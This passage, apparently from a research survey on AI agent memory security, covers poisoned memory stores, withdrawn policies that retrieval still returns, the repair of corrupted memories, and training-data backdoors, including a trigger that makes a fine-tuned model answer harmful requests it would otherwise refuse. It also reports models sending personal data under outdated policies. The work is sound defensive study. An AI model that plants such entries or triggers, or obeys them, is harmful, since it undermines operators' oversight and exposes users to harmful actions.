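There is little direct evidence on human review. A reviewer who was asked which legitimate requests a new rule would block might have noticed that SED's rule was too broad, since an automatic version of that check caught most such rules. But a reviewer who reads one record at a time would find nothing false in most of the *MemForm* attacks. To catch a biased selection, the reviewer would also need to see the records the agent left out.

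Automatic review makes mistakes too. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, ran four defences on conversations that contained no attack. In one defence, a language model judged each retrieved memory and dropped any that seemed untrustworthy. It dropped only 2.2 percent of the memories, but 14.9 percent of questions lost at least one. A blind audit of 50 dropped memories found good grounds for dropping only two.

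These mistakes had no detectable effect on the accuracy of the answers, and the defence used only 3 percent more tokens. Such mistakes may do more harm in a store of rulings, because the dropped entry could be the only refusal in the prompt. It would be safer to send suspicious rulings to a person than to drop them silently.

### Withdrawing a ruling and its effects

Marking a ruling as withdrawn doesn't necessarily stop a system from using it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five memory systems that keep or replace old entries in different ways. For each of nine scenarios, they stored an old policy that permitted something harmful, such as sending personal data to outside companies, and a newer policy that prohibited it. They then asked nine models to make decisions in these scenarios.

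Two systems, one with a default setting changed, returned the withdrawn policy every time and ranked it above its replacement. The models took the harmful action in 43.1 percent of 1,620 trials, but never did so when the software excluded withdrawn entries from the search. Telling the models to disregard outdated policies lowered the rate only to 37.2 percent, because nothing in the prompt showed which policy was outdated. Recording where each entry came from would not have helped, since the organisation itself had written the old policy.

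The filter works only if the system has recorded that the old policy was replaced. When the researchers stated the change in ordinary text and relied on the software to detect it, three of the five systems failed to record it in any of the nine scenarios. An operator should therefore mark withdrawn entries explicitly and test that the search excludes them.

Deletion can also do too much or too little. When agents in *MemSecBench* tried to repair a poisoned memory, they removed the planted rule in 86.3 percent of cases, but they removed it and kept every required good entry in only 56.1 percent. In one example from *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), an error had spread to three memories: a false observation, a statement derived from it and a short final answer. Several repair methods deleted all three, and the agent still gave the wrong answer. The paper's method also replayed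 the affected steps and recovered the right answer.

The same could happen with rulings. If SED's operator deleted the record of the original attack, the overly broad rule that SED learned from it would remain. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends isolating a suspicious entry and tracing what came from it before deleting anything, since deletion can destroy the evidence. Even then, a rollback based on tracing repairs only the later entries that someone has found. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends dated snapshots and logs of every write. Restoring a snapshot from before the attack removes even the entries that nobody has traced, but also every good ruling added since.

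### Is training data safer?

Fine-tuning avoids these problems only if the training data is clean. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much bad data it takes to corrupt a model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added training documents intended to make a model write gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger.

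The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training data. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were not. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of its training text.

The researchers also tested the attack on a norm, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The model still behaved normally when the trigger was absent.

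A store is usually easier to corrupt than a model's training, especially if the agent can write to the store. One entry can be enough, and it takes effect as soon as the retriever can find it. Someone who poisons training data has to produce more material and wait for a developer to train on it. But an operator can restrict its store to a few trusted authors, while anyone can publish web pages that may end up in training data. A poisoned store also normally affects only one operator, while a poisoned model would affect everyone who uses it.

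Poison should also be easier to detect in a store than in training data. An auditor can read a few hundred rulings and check the logs to see which ones the model received. Training data may contain billions of documents, and ordinary tests will miss a backdoor if they never include the trigger. The store's advantage is smaller when all the entries are genuine and the harm comes from how someone selected or ordered them.

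Damage is also easier to undo in a store than in a model, which may need retraining, provided the operator can find everything that came from the planted entry. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text weakened one backdoor only slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had introduced it. They did not test whether backdoors from pre-training would survive the safety training that developers normally add, so the danger from 250 documents in a finished commercial model is uncertain.

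If an operator later trains a model on its stored rulings, poisoned rulings can affect the model's weights. The fine-tuning results suggest that many good rulings would not dilute the effect of planted ones, so the operator should check the origin of every ruling before training on it.
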